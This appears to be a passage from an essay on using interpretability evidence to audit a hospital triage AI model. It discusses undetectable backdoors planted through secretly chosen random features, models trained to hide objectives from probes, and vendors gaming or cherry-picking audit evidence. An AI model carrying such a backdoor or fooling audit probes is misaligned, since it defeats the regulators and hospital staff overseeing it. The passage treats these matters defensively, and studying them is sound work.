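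The other result covers auditors who can see all the weights and the training data, and it applies to certain simple models built from random features. The trainer draws these features from a secret pattern that looks random, and finding the backdoor would require solving a mathematical problem that researchers believe is hard. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that no inspection method can be reliable for every kind of network, unless the hardness assumptions are false. They did not prove that this backdoor works in a large language model trained in the usual way.

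A model with such a backdoor would still match its hash, and a hospital could produce a valid proof that this model gave level 4. Controlling the training is a better defence. The second construction requires the trainer to choose the supposedly random numbers, so an approving body could block it by supplying those numbers and checking that the trainer used them. The hospital's adapter updates can already work this way. A downloaded base model lacks this protection if its developer kept no verifiable training record.

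### Optimists and sceptics in late 2026

Recent work gives some reason to expect that networks will become easier to read, because it suggests that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts less than is usually thought. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. In November, Anthropic researchers found in "Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1" that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

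If this holds for other models, auditors could describe internal activity in more familiar terms, but those descriptions would still fall far short of a certificate. Llama 3 70B has about 2.3 million neurons of the relevant kind, so if 10% had no single main function, that would be 230,000 neurons. An auditor would also have no list of correct activations to compare with the measured ones.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that interpretability research has had little practical effect so far, partly because researchers publish explanations without showing how to use them. Many studies use small models and single-token predictions, and few compare their methods with simpler ones. Most methods also require the model's weights, so customers of a closed model can't use them. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to state which decision an explanation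 would change, then test whether the decision improves. A radiologist, for example, needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features.

Seth and Sankarapu make the strongest case for using such evidence in audits. They don't think internal evidence can replace behavioural tests yet, but after reviewing 21 governance instruments they propose a voluntary trial on narrow claims. Adapted to the triage assistant, it could work as follows:

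1. The vendor makes a claim that can be tested, such as "the model rates suspected heart attacks at level 2 or higher".
2. It supplies a probe that detects such cases, an experiment showing which parts of the network the behaviour depends on, and a comparison of the model before and after the relevant training.
3. An independent body sets minimum standards in advance. These include an AUROC of at least 0.95 for the probe, and an effect of at least 1.5 standard deviations when the experimenter disables the identified parts.
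4. A verifier repeats everything inside attested hardware, using no more than about one day on one H100.
5. The verifier publishes the result even if the evidence doesn't hold up.

Seth and Sankarapu consider probes and smaller experiments feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, a range that includes the hospital's model. Full experiments on models above 405 billion parameters are not yet feasible in protected hardware. They acknowledge that regulators might replace weak behavioural evidence with weak internal evidence. Requiring three kinds of evidence makes this less likely, because a vendor would have to game all of them.

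Their AUROC standard should be stricter. The agent probe with an AUROC of 0.979 would pass easily, yet it missed more than four-fifths of cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A standard for triage should set a minimum detection rate at a false-alarm rate the hospital can manage.

### What a regulator could accept now

A regulator could reasonably accept an internal measurement as a warning that prompts a human review, but should not accept it as proof that an answer was safe or that a model has no hidden objective. A model can easily produce a clean reading even if it is wrong, was trained to hide something, or has a fault the probe wasn't designed to detect.

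Several of Fields's measurements could serve as warnings of this kind. Gradient spikes belong in the record of each adapter update. Drift can be a sign that the hospital's patients have changed and that the hospital should repeat its clinical tests. A temperature alarm is a good reason to check the server. None of these uses requires an approving body to certify that the network is "healthy".

The approval for a probe should include the probe's hash, the layer it reads, its threshold and what staff should do after an alarm. The approving body should choose the test notes and report how many real cases the probe caught and how many false alarms it raised. If the hospital can review five false alarms a day, the false-alarm rate has to be at most 0.01%. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 ordinary notes with no false alarms. In the vendor variant, the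 vendor would have to run the probe and return a signed reading with each answer.

Self-hosting also lets the hospital keep everything needed to repeat the calculation behind request 8812. The assessor could then recompute the activations three months later and apply a probe, even if nobody had run it on the day. But as with repeated audits, either side could try many probes and present only the most convenient result. The approval should therefore name the probe and its threshold, so that neither the hospital nor the family can choose them after seeing the readings.
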